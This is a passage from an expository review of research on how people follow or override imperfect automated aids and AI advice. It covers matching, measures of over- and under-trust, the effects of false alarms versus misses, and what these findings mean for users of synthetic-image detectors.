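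Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms and found much less matching. Their 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm checked containers of the product. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and an FPR of 40%, and the researchers varied the base rate so that the PPV was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The students practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's exact record. All-or-none responding was the best policy because they could not inspect the containers themselves, and they gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

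The students' average response rate roughly matched the PPV for PPVs up to 0.5, but 35 of the 56 students responded to at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. With PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all alarms. With PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all, 3 responded to all, and 16 did something in between. Averaging people who always respond with people who never do can produce a rate that matches the PPV, even if hardly anyone responds at that rate.

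The students with mixed responses did not closely match their response rates to the PPV either. They responded to 20% of the alarms at a PPV of 0.1, 47% at 0.3, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. All of these rates differed significantly from the PPV except the one at 0.3, which came from just five people. The students at a PPV of 0.5 lost no points on the alarm task by mixing, because every policy is right half of the time there.

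The students matched even less when the alarm stayed silent. In the three groups with the highest NPVs, every student let at least 90% of the approved containers pass. In the group with a PPV of 0.7, the alarm's hit rate and FPR imply an NPV of about 0.72, so matchers would have overridden about 28% of the silences, but the students overrode fewer than 10%.

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, observed a similar contrast develop over time. Their 41 participants steered a moving target with a joystick while an aid warned them of threats in a separate set of photographs, which they could open to check. The aid's warnings were right 70% of the time and its all-clears 84%. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the share of warnings that participants followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of all-clears rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages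 moved towards the matching rate. But by the last quarter, 31 of the 41 participants followed either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the warnings without checking, split almost evenly between the two. The low group is hard to interpret because it may include both people who opened the photographs every time and people who ignored the warnings.

Schuler later ran a version with 125 students in five groups. Students lost about 4 points on the steering task when they opened the photographs and gained at most 5 for a right answer, so under Yang's rule they should never have checked. They should have followed every warning if the PPV was above 0.5 and none if it was below. In the last quarter, at PPVs of 0.18, 0.33, 0.46, 0.57 and 0.67, they followed 6%, 18%, 29%, 53% and 54% of all warnings without checking. These rates again resemble matching, though they are somewhat low. But the students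 were still checking between 40% and 65% of the warnings. Of the warnings they did not check, they followed roughly 14%, 39%, 85%, 88% and 96%. This is closer to the sharp step of an all-or-none policy, though the students chose which warnings to check, which may have sharpened the step.

The same ambiguity affects research that pools group averages. When Schuler combined results from 22 studies, the rate at which people followed the verdict without checking rose by 0.74 points for each point of PPV after alarms, and by 0.89 points for each point of NPV after silences. Perfect matching would give a slope of 1, but so could an increase in the share of people who follow every verdict as predictive value rises.

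*Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022) tested for matching in decisions with money at stake. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and some received recommendations from an AI system of high or low reliability. Their behaviour was consistent with matching only in their compliance with the low-reliability system. The more reliable system improved their accuracy and their reliance (how often they followed advice not to bet), but did not affect compliance. The payoffs encouraged risk-taking, and the researchers concluded that the advice was mainly useful for deciding when not to bet.

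Most people who use an image detector can see the image, which makes matching harder to identify. Manzey and colleagues cite a review by Bliss in which up to 52% of participants responded all-or-none when they could not verify an alarm, but no more than 12% did when they could. Mixed responses are often the right policy for people with their own evidence. In the 200-image example, the ideal user with a d′ of 2 follows 93% of the flags and 86% of the clearances, close to the detector's predictive values of 89% and 82%. Those totals alone would not distinguish her from a matcher. But she follows 98% of the hits and only 52% of the false alarms, whereas a matcher who could not tell hits from false alarms would follow both at the same rate. She would be right 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the matcher.

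## Telling over-trust from under-trust

People over-trust a detector when they follow it more than its accuracy and their own skill justify, and under-trust it when they follow it less. Both terms describe people's behaviour rather than their feelings about the tool. Researchers have to compare that behaviour with a standard to tell which is happening, and different standards can lead to opposite conclusions.

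### Four errors of use

A person judging images with a detector's help can make four kinds of mistakes. The counts below are for the user in the 200-image example.

| Error of use | The detector was | How often she made it | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a false alarm | wrong | 6 of 10 | over-trust |
| Dismissing a correct flag | right | 16 of 80 | under-trust |
| Accepting a missed fake | wrong | 15 of 20 | over-trust |
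| Doubting a correct clearance | right | 9 of 90 | under-trust |

The labels in the last column are based on how much the person seems to have trusted the detector. Someone who accepts a wrong verdict seems to have trusted it too much, because more scepticism would have led her to the right answer, and someone who rejects a correct verdict seems to have trusted it too little. Raees and Papangelis found this rule in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) applied it to writing. Their 34 participants edited a language model's answers to customer questions, and the researchers treated the model's invented statements as incorrect advice.

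The rule is popular partly because researchers need to know only whether the image is synthetic, the detector's verdict and the user's final answer. They can therefore use it even when participants see the image and the label together.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring the policy

By this rule, the user in the example over-trusts her detector, because she accepts 70% of its wrong verdicts and rejects only 15% of its correct ones. But she under-trusts it when judged by her policy, because she follows 83% of its verdicts and should follow nearly all of them if both kinds of error are equally bad.

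An ideal user with the same eyesight would look even worse under the outcome rule. She would accept about 99% of the wrong verdicts, because she could rarely tell they were wrong, but she would get 170 images right instead of 154. If a designer saw the 70% and added a notice urging people to doubt the detector, this user would probably become less accurate.

The problem is partly that the two rates have very different denominators. Her 70% stands for 21 images and her 15% for 25, so she got more images wrong by rejecting correct verdicts. But counting images instead of rates would not fix the rule, because it would still judge each decision by something the user could not know when she made it. Even the ideal user with a d′ of 2 believes about half of the false alarms.

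The rule also does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. The picture editor who most fears publishing a fake should doubt about 41 of the 90 correct clearances. The outcome rule would count all of those doubts as under-trust, even though she was doing her job well.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues use Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. "Reliance" here means dependence in general. They point to a contradiction in the research. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. But when the same experiments are scored by outcome,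 most of the loss appears to come from people accepting the AI's mistakes. The user in the example also does better with the detector than alone but worse than the detector by itself.

Outcome scores can also improve without anyone getting better at recognising bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations increased how often people followed the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, which raises the score whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

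### The unaided baseline

To measure how much of people's agreement with a detector is due to its influence, researchers need an unaided baseline of how the same people judge comparable images without it.

Suppose the user in the example is unbiased when she works alone, with a cutoff C of 0. With a d′ of 0.6, she would call about 62% of synthetic images and 38% of real ones synthetic. Without seeing any labels, she would call about 53 of the 90 images that the detector flags synthetic (59%) and about 63 of the 110 that it clears real (57%). Her agreement scores with the detector are 78% for compliance and 87% for reliance, so the detector adds about 19 points to compliance and 30 to reliance.

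Relative to her baseline, she also follows the detector's clearances more than its flags, even though clearances are right less often (82% of the time, compared with 89% for flags). She moves 70% of the way from her baseline to full reliance on clearances, but less than half of the way to full compliance with flags.

The same two agreement scores would mean something different if she were suspicious by habit. With an unaided C of −0.5, she would match about 76% of the flags and 38% of the clearances on her own, so the detector's flags would have hardly affected her, while its clearances would have reassured her a great deal. A researcher who compares only how people respond to the two labels cannot tell these two users apart.

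### Measuring the shift in cutoff

Percentage points are an awkward unit for influence, because a user who already matches 90% of the flags has little room to move. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, instead measure how far each label moves a person's cutoff, a method from their earlier work:

compliance = C(control) − C(alert)

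reliance = C(no alert) − C(control)

The control cutoff comes from trials without the detector. The detector gives an alert when it flags an image as synthetic and "no alert" when it clears the image. Compliance and reliance are both positive when a person takes these labels into account and zero when the person ignores them.

The user in the example calls 80% of the hits and 60% of the false alarms synthetic, so her cutoff after a flag is −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.60)], or −0.55. After a clearance she calls 25% of the missed fakes and 10% of the genuine images synthetic, so her cutoff is 0.98. If her control cutoff is 0, her compliance is 0.55 and her reliance is 0.98. For someone as good as she is at spotting fakes by eye, the ideal shifts are about 3.5 after a flag and 2.5 after a clearance. By this measure, too, she under-trusts both labels, and she under-trusts flags more than clearances.

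Adding the two measures cancels the control cutoff and leaves the distance between her two cutoffs, which is 1.5. The ideal distance is about 6 however serious she considers each kind of error, so caring more about one kind would not justify her behaviour.

The measure requires a block of unaided trials and many mistakes by the detector. Ten false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate. If she had believed all ten, z would be infinite, so the researcher would have to adjust the proportion before computing the measure.

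Wiczorek and Meyer used the measure with 80 students, who sorted pictures of bars into intact and faulty products by the length of the bars. Half of the products were faulty, and a right answer gained as many points as a wrong one lost. The students first worked alone, with an average d′ of about 1.8, and then did 200 trials with an aid that displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". Half of the students had an aid that was better than they were (d′ 2.6, with a PPV and NPV of 0.9), and half had one that was worse (d′ 1.05, with both values at 0.7). Some learned after each of these trials whether they had been right. The ideal shifts in the table come from applying the formulas for the ideal cutoff to an unbiased person with the students' average d′.

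| Aid | Feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal for each | Joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Better than the students | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Worse than the students | yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Worse than the students | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, the students underused the better aid. It is doubtful that they also overused the worse one, although Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that they did, on the grounds that they should have ignored it and did worse with it than alone. Even a weak aid carries some information, and if its errors were independent of the students', shifting both cutoffs by about 0.5 would have raised their d′ from 1.8 to about 2.0. The students shifted their cutoffs by roughly that much or less, but their d′ fell to 1.6. Their use of the aid was therefore about right on average,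 and something else must have lowered their d′. They may have looked less carefully once they had help, moved their cutoffs erratically from one picture to the next, or grown tired, since the aided trials came last. A cutoff shift measures how much a label swayed someone, and it can be ideal even when the final judgements are poor.

### Recording a first answer

A block of unaided trials gives a baseline for each person. Asking people for an answer before showing the advice, then letting them revise their answer, gives a baseline for each image. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this.

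Suppose that the user in the example had given first answers at her unaided level and had never abandoned one that the detector agreed with. Her answers might have looked like this:

| Outcome | Detector agreed with her first answer | Detector disagreed | She switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 49 | 31 | 15 |
| False alarm | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct clearance | 56 | 34 | 25 |
| Missed fake | 7 | 13 | 8 |

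She accepts 21 wrong verdicts, as before, but 11 of them match answers she had already given. The outcome rule counts all 21 as over-trust, although the detector changed her answer in only 10 cases.

The simplest measure of this kind is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer. Hers is 50 of 84, or 60%. It measures influence much better than agreement does, but it doesn't distinguish switches to correct answers from switches to wrong ones.

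If people give a number instead of a label, researchers can compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who thinks an image is 30% likely to be synthetic, sees a detector's score of 90% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. They would still call the image real, so the switch fraction wouldn't reflect the detector's influence. The weight of advice can be calculated only if the detector shows a score, and it is undefined when that score equals the person's first estimate. It doesn't depend on whether the image is actually synthetic, so a high weight may or may not be justified.

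Schemmer and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures that account for whether the person's first answer and the advice were correct, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she kept her answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The user in the example has a RAIR of 40/65, or 62%, and an RSR of 9/19, or 47%.

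Both measures leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, so coincidental agreement doesn't count as reliance. They also have to be read together. Someone who switched at random in 60% of disagreements would have a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 40%, so the user is only slightly better than chance at choosing when to switch. An intervention that makes people readier to switch will usually raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that showed people examples. These led to a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case, and a lower RSR than no explanation.

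However, RAIR and RSR still measure outcomes. The ideal user with a d′ of 0.6 would switch to the detector's answer in almost every disagreement, so her RAIR would be near 100% and her RSR near zero. Her low RSR would look like serious over-trust, but raising it would lose her more correct answers than it saved.

### How much to follow, and when

Guo and colleagues separate two faults that all of these scores mix together. A person may follow the AI in too many or too few disagreements, or she may follow it in the wrong ones. Their method treats each disagreement as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's, and compares four levels of performance:

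- The baseline is what the better of the two, person or AI, achieves alone.
- The benchmark is what a perfectly rational chooser would achieve with the available information.
- The constrained benchmark is what that chooser would achieve if she had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.
- The last level is the real person's own performance.

The drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The further drop to the person's actual performance is the discrimination loss, which comes from misjudging when to side with the AI in a disagreement. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to express each as a share of the most that cooperation could gain.

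For the user in the example, the baseline is 85%. If the rational chooser sees only what she sees, the benchmark is also about 85%, because eyesight this poor adds almost nothing to the detector. The gap between the two is close to zero, so dividing by it would be meaningless, and percentage points are the better measure. A rational chooser who could follow the detector in only 60% of disagreements would get about 78% right, and the user got 77%. So, contrary to the outcome rule's result, about seven of the eight points she loses come from following the detector too little, and about one comes from following it in the wrong cases.

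The split between reliance loss and discrimination loss depends on how much the rational chooser is assumed to know. If she could tell in every disagreement which answer was right, the benchmark would rise to 94.5% and the constrained benchmark to 87%. The reliance loss would be 7.5 points and the discrimination loss 10. This matters for the published results because Guo and colleagues estimated their benchmarks with a method they describe as an upper bound. The method is fitted to the same answers it then evaluates, so its rational chooser can have knowledge that no participant could have had. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

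One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Bansal and colleagues, gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed it too often, but find that this explains very little of the loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In that situation, telling people to trust the AI less would achieve little, and they would gain more from help recognising the questions it gets wrong. The user in the example needs different help, such as being told how accurate her detector is.

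The method needs a first answer for each item and a choice between two options. It does not show whether a discrimination loss arises because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour. In another reanalysis, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss, but a slightly larger discrimination loss, than those who saw it from the start. Most people who use an image detector see the picture and the label together, so experiments that ask for a first answer may make users look better at deciding how much to follow the detector than they are in practice.

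### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Many researchers also ask people how much they trust the tool. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and distinguishes it from acting on that party's advice. Trust in this sense is an attitude, only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

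A single trust rating covers both of a detector's labels, although people may treat the two differently. Wiczorek and Meyer asked students to rate their trust in the aid on a five-point scale after practising with it. The ratings correlated with later reliance (r = 0.31) but not with compliance. Feedback raised both compliance and reliance without affecting trust ratings, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed this effect.

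Behaviour depends on more than the user's opinion of the tool. The picture editor may think highly of her detector and still reject half the images it clears, because publishing a fake would do so much harm. Someone who cannot tell real faces from synthetic ones may follow a detector she distrusts because she has nothing better. Drnec and colleagues add that trust may not develop when little is at stake, which is a reason for caution about trust ratings from experiments where a wrong answer has no consequences.

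Questionnaires can still help explain why people under-trust a tool, since behaviour alone cannot separate distrust of the tool from confidence in oneself. According to one common theory, people follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. The students trusted the better aid about as much as themselves, although it was clearly more accurate. But their self-confidence did not predict how much they used either aid, so their ratings gave the theory little support. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect instead that people think of themselves and the aid as a team, and feel that they should both take some of its advice and contribute something themselves. This would explain why the students made some use of a poor aid and too little use of a good one, but the experiment did not test it.

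## How false alarms and misses change what people do

False alarms lower a detector's PPV, and misses lower its NPV. For a user who judges well, false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. This prediction is called the independence hypothesis. Dixon and colleagues found that Meyer's 2004 framework implied it but did not state it.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, list two alternatives. False alarms and misses might each lower both compliance and reliance, as one would expect if people form a single opinion of the whole tool. Or false alarms might lower both, while misses lower only reliance. The difference matters when setting a detector's threshold, because lowering the threshold should make people believe the flags less and the clearances more. If false alarms also weaken belief in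 clearances, that increase in belief may never appear.

Changing the threshold changes both predictive values at once, so it is a poor test of the hypothesis. A better test changes one predictive value and keeps the other constant.

### A gauge, a joystick and a faulty alarm

The students with the faulty alarms took part in such a test, in which Dixon and colleagues divided 32 students into four groups of eight. The students watched a gauge while tracking a target with a joystick. To read the gauge, they added up two scales and compared the sum with a safe range that changed every time. A failure occurred on half of the 30-second trials, and at the end of each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had answered correctly.

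One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had faulty aids. One faulty aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure, so its PPV was 0.56 and its NPV was 1. The other missed failures but gave no false alarms, so its PPV was 1 and its NPV was 0.56. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Agreed with correct alerts | Agreed with correct silences | Agreed with false alarms | Agreed with missed failures |
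|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.96 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.35 | – |
| Prone to misses | 1.00 | 0.82 | – | 0.05 |

These rates fit the independence hypothesis fairly well. Students agreed with correct alerts less often when the aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures, and they agreed with correct silences less often when it missed failures. False alarms barely affected agreement with silences (0.92, against 0.93 with the perfect aid), although the aid that gave false alarms stayed silent on only eight trials per student.

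The evidence against independence comes from how accurately students tracked with the joystick. A student who relies on a silent alarm can ignore the gauge and concentrate on tracking, so Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert.

| Aid | Tracking error | Time to respond to a true alert | Sensitivity to failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
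| None | 131 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 98 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 243 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 182 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

(The text of the paper gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, but it also says that the perfect aid improved tracking, so it seems to have swapped them.)

The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they tracked much worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials with no failure and no alert. By this measure, false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance. Misses lowered only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked worse, as expected, but responded to true alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid.

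The false-alarm group's slow responses to true alerts are an example of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond late to the next alert or ignore it. These students still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge, and they took longer than students who had no alarm.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for why false alarms reduced reliance. The false-alarm aid interrupted students on 72 of 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one, and the interruptions may have disrupted their tracking. False alarms are also more noticeable and more annoying than misses, so they may have lowered students' opinion of the whole aid. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge the alert when it came.

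The third explanation would weaken the case against independence. The students could expect an alert on nine trials out of ten, and only slightly more than half of those alerts would be right. Reading the gauge in advance was a sensible way to prepare, and did not necessarily mean that they distrusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students then took longer to respond, but someone who looks early may still look again when the alert sounds. The joystick results therefore show that false alarms drew attention away from the other task, but they are weaker evidence that people distrusted the aid's silence.

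### Changing one predictive value at a time

Each faulty aid in that experiment had one signal that was always right, which may have made the contrast between its two signals unusually obvious. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided this by giving 60 students aids that produced both false alarms and misses. The students saw a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and decided whether it contained a 3, as half of the grids did. A red or green cue showed the aid's verdict before each picture, and the students learned after each answer whether they were right.

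In two groups, the PPV was 0.9 and the NPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. In the other two, the NPV was 0.9 and the PPV was either 0.75 or 0.95. All students alternated between blocks with and without the aid, so the researchers could measure compliance and reliance as shifts from each student's unaided cutoff.

Compliance did not differ significantly between the two NPV groups. Reliance differed between the two PPV groups, and with a PPV of 0.75 it was not reliably above zero. On average, students in that group hardly moved their cutoff after a green cue, even though the cue was right 90% of the time. With an unaided d′ of a little over 1, a student who judged well would have shifted her cutoff by about 2 after a green cue, whatever the PPV. The PPV and NPV also imply that the aid with more false alarms caught slightly more of the targets (92% against 89%), so its users had no reason to fear that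 it would miss more.

The researchers also compared how fast students answered with and without the aid. A correct green cue saved 0.94 seconds when the PPV was 0.95 and 0.42 seconds when it was 0.75, so by this measure low PPV weakened reliance but did not eliminate it. Confidence ratings showed no such effect. The study found no effect of NPV on compliance, but with only 15 students in each group, it may have missed a small one.

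Students gave both kinds of cue too little weight overall. By the last block, students with the weaker aids reached a d′ of about 1.5, but they would have reached 1.9 by copying every cue. Those with the better aids reached about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for copying. False alarms therefore worsened an existing tendency to under-trust the aid.

### Spillover in both directions

Results from other target-finding experiments differ on how much each type of error affects both compliance and reliance. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. This rules out the idea that each error affects only one behaviour. It also counts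 against the idea that both behaviours depend on a single opinion of the aid, because either error would then have lowered both together. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four theories with data from a similar task and concluded that only a theory with several processes could explain how people behaved.

The spillover may occur because people find it hard to judge the reliability of different things separately. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) gave 36 people two gauges, each with its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form one estimate of reliability for both aids instead of judging each by its own record. If people do this with two separate devices, they may well do it with two labels from the same device.

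Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, found the asymmetry and attributed it to how noticeable false alarms are. A false alarm is a message about something that is not there, whereas a miss may give the user nothing to notice. The asymmetry shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. But noticeability cannot be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues found an asymmetry even though they displayed both verdicts equally clearly and gave feedback on both.

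Their alternative is that people are more afraid of missing a target than of reporting one that isn't there. Any loss of confidence in the aid, whatever its cause, would then first make them less willing to accept an all-clear. They cite an experiment in which Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that compliance fell by about 25% when the PPV went from 0.9 to 0.7, and reliance fell by about the same amount when the NPV went from 0.98 to 0.93. The NPV fell by less than the PPV, but both changes cut the odds that the aid was right by a factor of almost four, from 9:1 to 2.3:1 for alarms and from 49:1 to 13:1 for silences. Someone who combines the verdict with her own evidence should ideally shift her cutoff by nearly the same amount in both cases, so the result does not require a special fear of misses.

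Wiczorek and Meyer's later paper, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), used the digit pictures in an experiment that let 72 students look again before answering. Looking again lost them 2 points, a right answer earned 10, and a wrong answer lost 10. Half of the students thought they were screening for cancer, and the others sorting two types of tissue. In the cancer version, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often rechecked whichever verdict it gave, while those whose aid was prone to misses rechecked mainly the all-clears. In the tissue version, students with the false-alarm-prone aid rechecked much less.

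The pattern fits the idea that when the stakes seem high, false alarms make people doubt both verdicts. The support is weak, though, because the type of aid had no statistically significant effect on which verdict people rechecked. Students also rechecked all-clears more often than alerts when both were equally reliable. Wiczorek and Meyer see this as evidence that the students feared missing something. The task may also have contributed, since students could confirm a 3 as soon as they saw one but had to check all nine digits to rule it out.

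Some experiments found no asymmetry between the effects of misses and false alarms. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, participants screened simulated baggage with an aid prone to one error or the other, and a points system encouraged them to be cautious, lenient or neutral. They reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither error was generally more harmful to speed or accuracy. Schuler had students search photographs for threats, with feedback after every trial, and found that they adapted to the PPV and NPV independently. In his pooled analysis of earlier studies, the rate at which people checked an aid's verdict rose by 0.90 points for each point of NPV lost and by 0.52 for each point of PPV lost. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but it also suggests that people are at least as sensitive to misses as to false alarms.

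The cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to respond to later alarms, does not always occur. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes participants who ignored road-hazard warnings whether the warnings' reliability was high or low, and cites driving studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the false alarm rate changed. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that the effect depended partly on how urgent a spoken alarm sounded.

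### When trust carries the effect

Errors may change behaviour by lowering trust. Researchers test this kind of explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Chancey noted in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* that several studies had failed to confirm this explanation when they took into account whether trust changed before behaviour.

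Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust matters only when people have a clear choice whether to depend on the system and something is at risk. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system helped with a second task. Each participant used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. Half the participants were in a high-risk condition.

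As the independence hypothesis predicts, the false alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance. False alarms affected compliance through trust, but the analysis favoured the view that misses did not affect reliance through trust. One explanation is that people have to decide whether to believe an alarm, but can keep checking a silent system without consciously deciding anything about it.

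The researchers also divided trust into three beliefs: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. In the high-risk group only, false alarms lowered compliance through the belief about what the designers meant the system to do, and affected reliance through the belief about how it works. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports that these effects began with the belief about performance, which influenced the other two.

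The indirect effect on reliance is surprising because the false alarm rate had no overall effect on reliance. Both results can be true if the indirect effect was small or something else cancelled it. False alarms may therefore weaken people's trust in a system when it gives no alarm, without visibly changing their behaviour. Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust, even though behaviour in their experiment separated clearly into the two measures. Zhou and colleagues later tested this model with synthetic faces.

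### Raising the false alarm rate of an image aid

In all of these experiments that reported clear spillover from false alarms, people either got feedback or had a good chance of seeing the errors themselves. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested an image-recognition aid without giving feedback during the main trials. Seventy people searched sonar images of the seabed for mines, which were present in half the images. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

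At one setting, the aid flagged 12% of the images without mines and caught 78% of the mines. At the other, it flagged 24% and caught 90%. It classified 83% of the images correctly at both settings, but from the first to the second its PPV fell from 0.87 to 0.79 and its NPV rose from 0.80 to 0.88. A user who judged the aid accurately should therefore have complied slightly less and relied slightly more at the second setting.

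Participants who did not know about the change reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and Knocton and colleagues attribute it to people relying too heavily on the aid. But reports would also rise simply because the aid flags more images. Someone who followed nine out of ten verdicts of each kind at both settings would report a mine in 46 of 100 images at the first and 56 at the second. The increase therefore does not show that participants trusted the aid's flags more. The researchers did not report compliance and reliance separately, so a small drop in compliance could have gone unnoticed.

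Participants who knew the false alarm rate were about equally ready to report mines at both settings. Since the aid flagged more images at one setting, they probably followed its flags less there, or its clearances more, as the predictive values justified. However, the instructions said that false alarms would occur on 12% or 24% "of the trials", when these were percentages of the mine-free images only. Anyone who took the wording literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were, which may explain part of the participants' caution.

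Trust ratings did not change with the false alarm rate, although informed participants trusted the aid more at both settings. Without feedback, participants may not have noticed the extra false alarms, or they may have responded to the aid's overall accuracy, which stayed the same.

### Why a convincing fake changes the situation

Someone judging synthetic images usually gets no feedback and often cannot see whether the detector made an error. Dixon's students got immediate feedback and could often see errors for themselves, since students without an aid had a d′ of 3, which corresponds to about 93% accuracy on an even mix. The digit pictures were much harder, but the students who judged them still learned the correct answer after each response. By contrast, the students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study could not tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, so they could not have seen which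 of a detector's verdicts were wrong.

A user without feedback can only compare the detector's verdicts with her own impressions. Suppose that her unaided accuracy is a and that she and the detector err independently. If the detector is right on a share p of the images, it will agree with her on

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

of them. The user in the 200-image example is right 62% of the time on her own, and her detector is right 85% of the time. It would therefore agree with her first impressions on only about 58% of the images. If she took disagreement as a sign of error, she would greatly underestimate a good detector.

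She would also barely notice if the detector got worse. If its false alarms tripled from 10 to 30, its accuracy would fall 10 points, to 75%, but its agreement with her would fall only 2.4 points. For someone as accurate as Dixon's unaided students, the same change would lower agreement by almost 9 points. For someone who can only guess, agreement would stay at 50% however many errors the detector made.

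The cry-wolf effect should therefore be weak for convincing images unless users learn about the false alarms in some other way. When a detector flags a photographer's own picture, the photographer knows at once that the flag is wrong. A missed fake is harder to discover because usually only the person who made it knows it is fake. False alarms may be more noticeable than misses outside the laboratory too, and people who hear about them may come to distrust all of the detector's flags, or even its clearances. The alarm experiments make this plausible, but none tested it with synthetic images.

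When people can spot some of the fakes themselves, as with the dispute photographs that Tan and colleagues collected, they will notice some of the detector's errors, probably the obvious ones, and overlook others. A user might then dismiss a detector for missing a clumsy fake that she would have caught anyway, even though it could still help her with the images she finds difficult.

An image detector displays a label for both verdicts, so it is more like the red and green cues than Dixon's voice alarm. Low PPV still damaged reliance on those cues. But in Dixon's experiment, the strongest evidence of lower reliance came from where students directed their attention, while their agreement with correct silences hardly changed. An experiment that records only whether people answered "synthetic" or "real" could miss a similar effect. Measuring how long people study an image labeled "real", or how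 often they search for its source, could reveal it.

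## An experiment that measured both with synthetic faces

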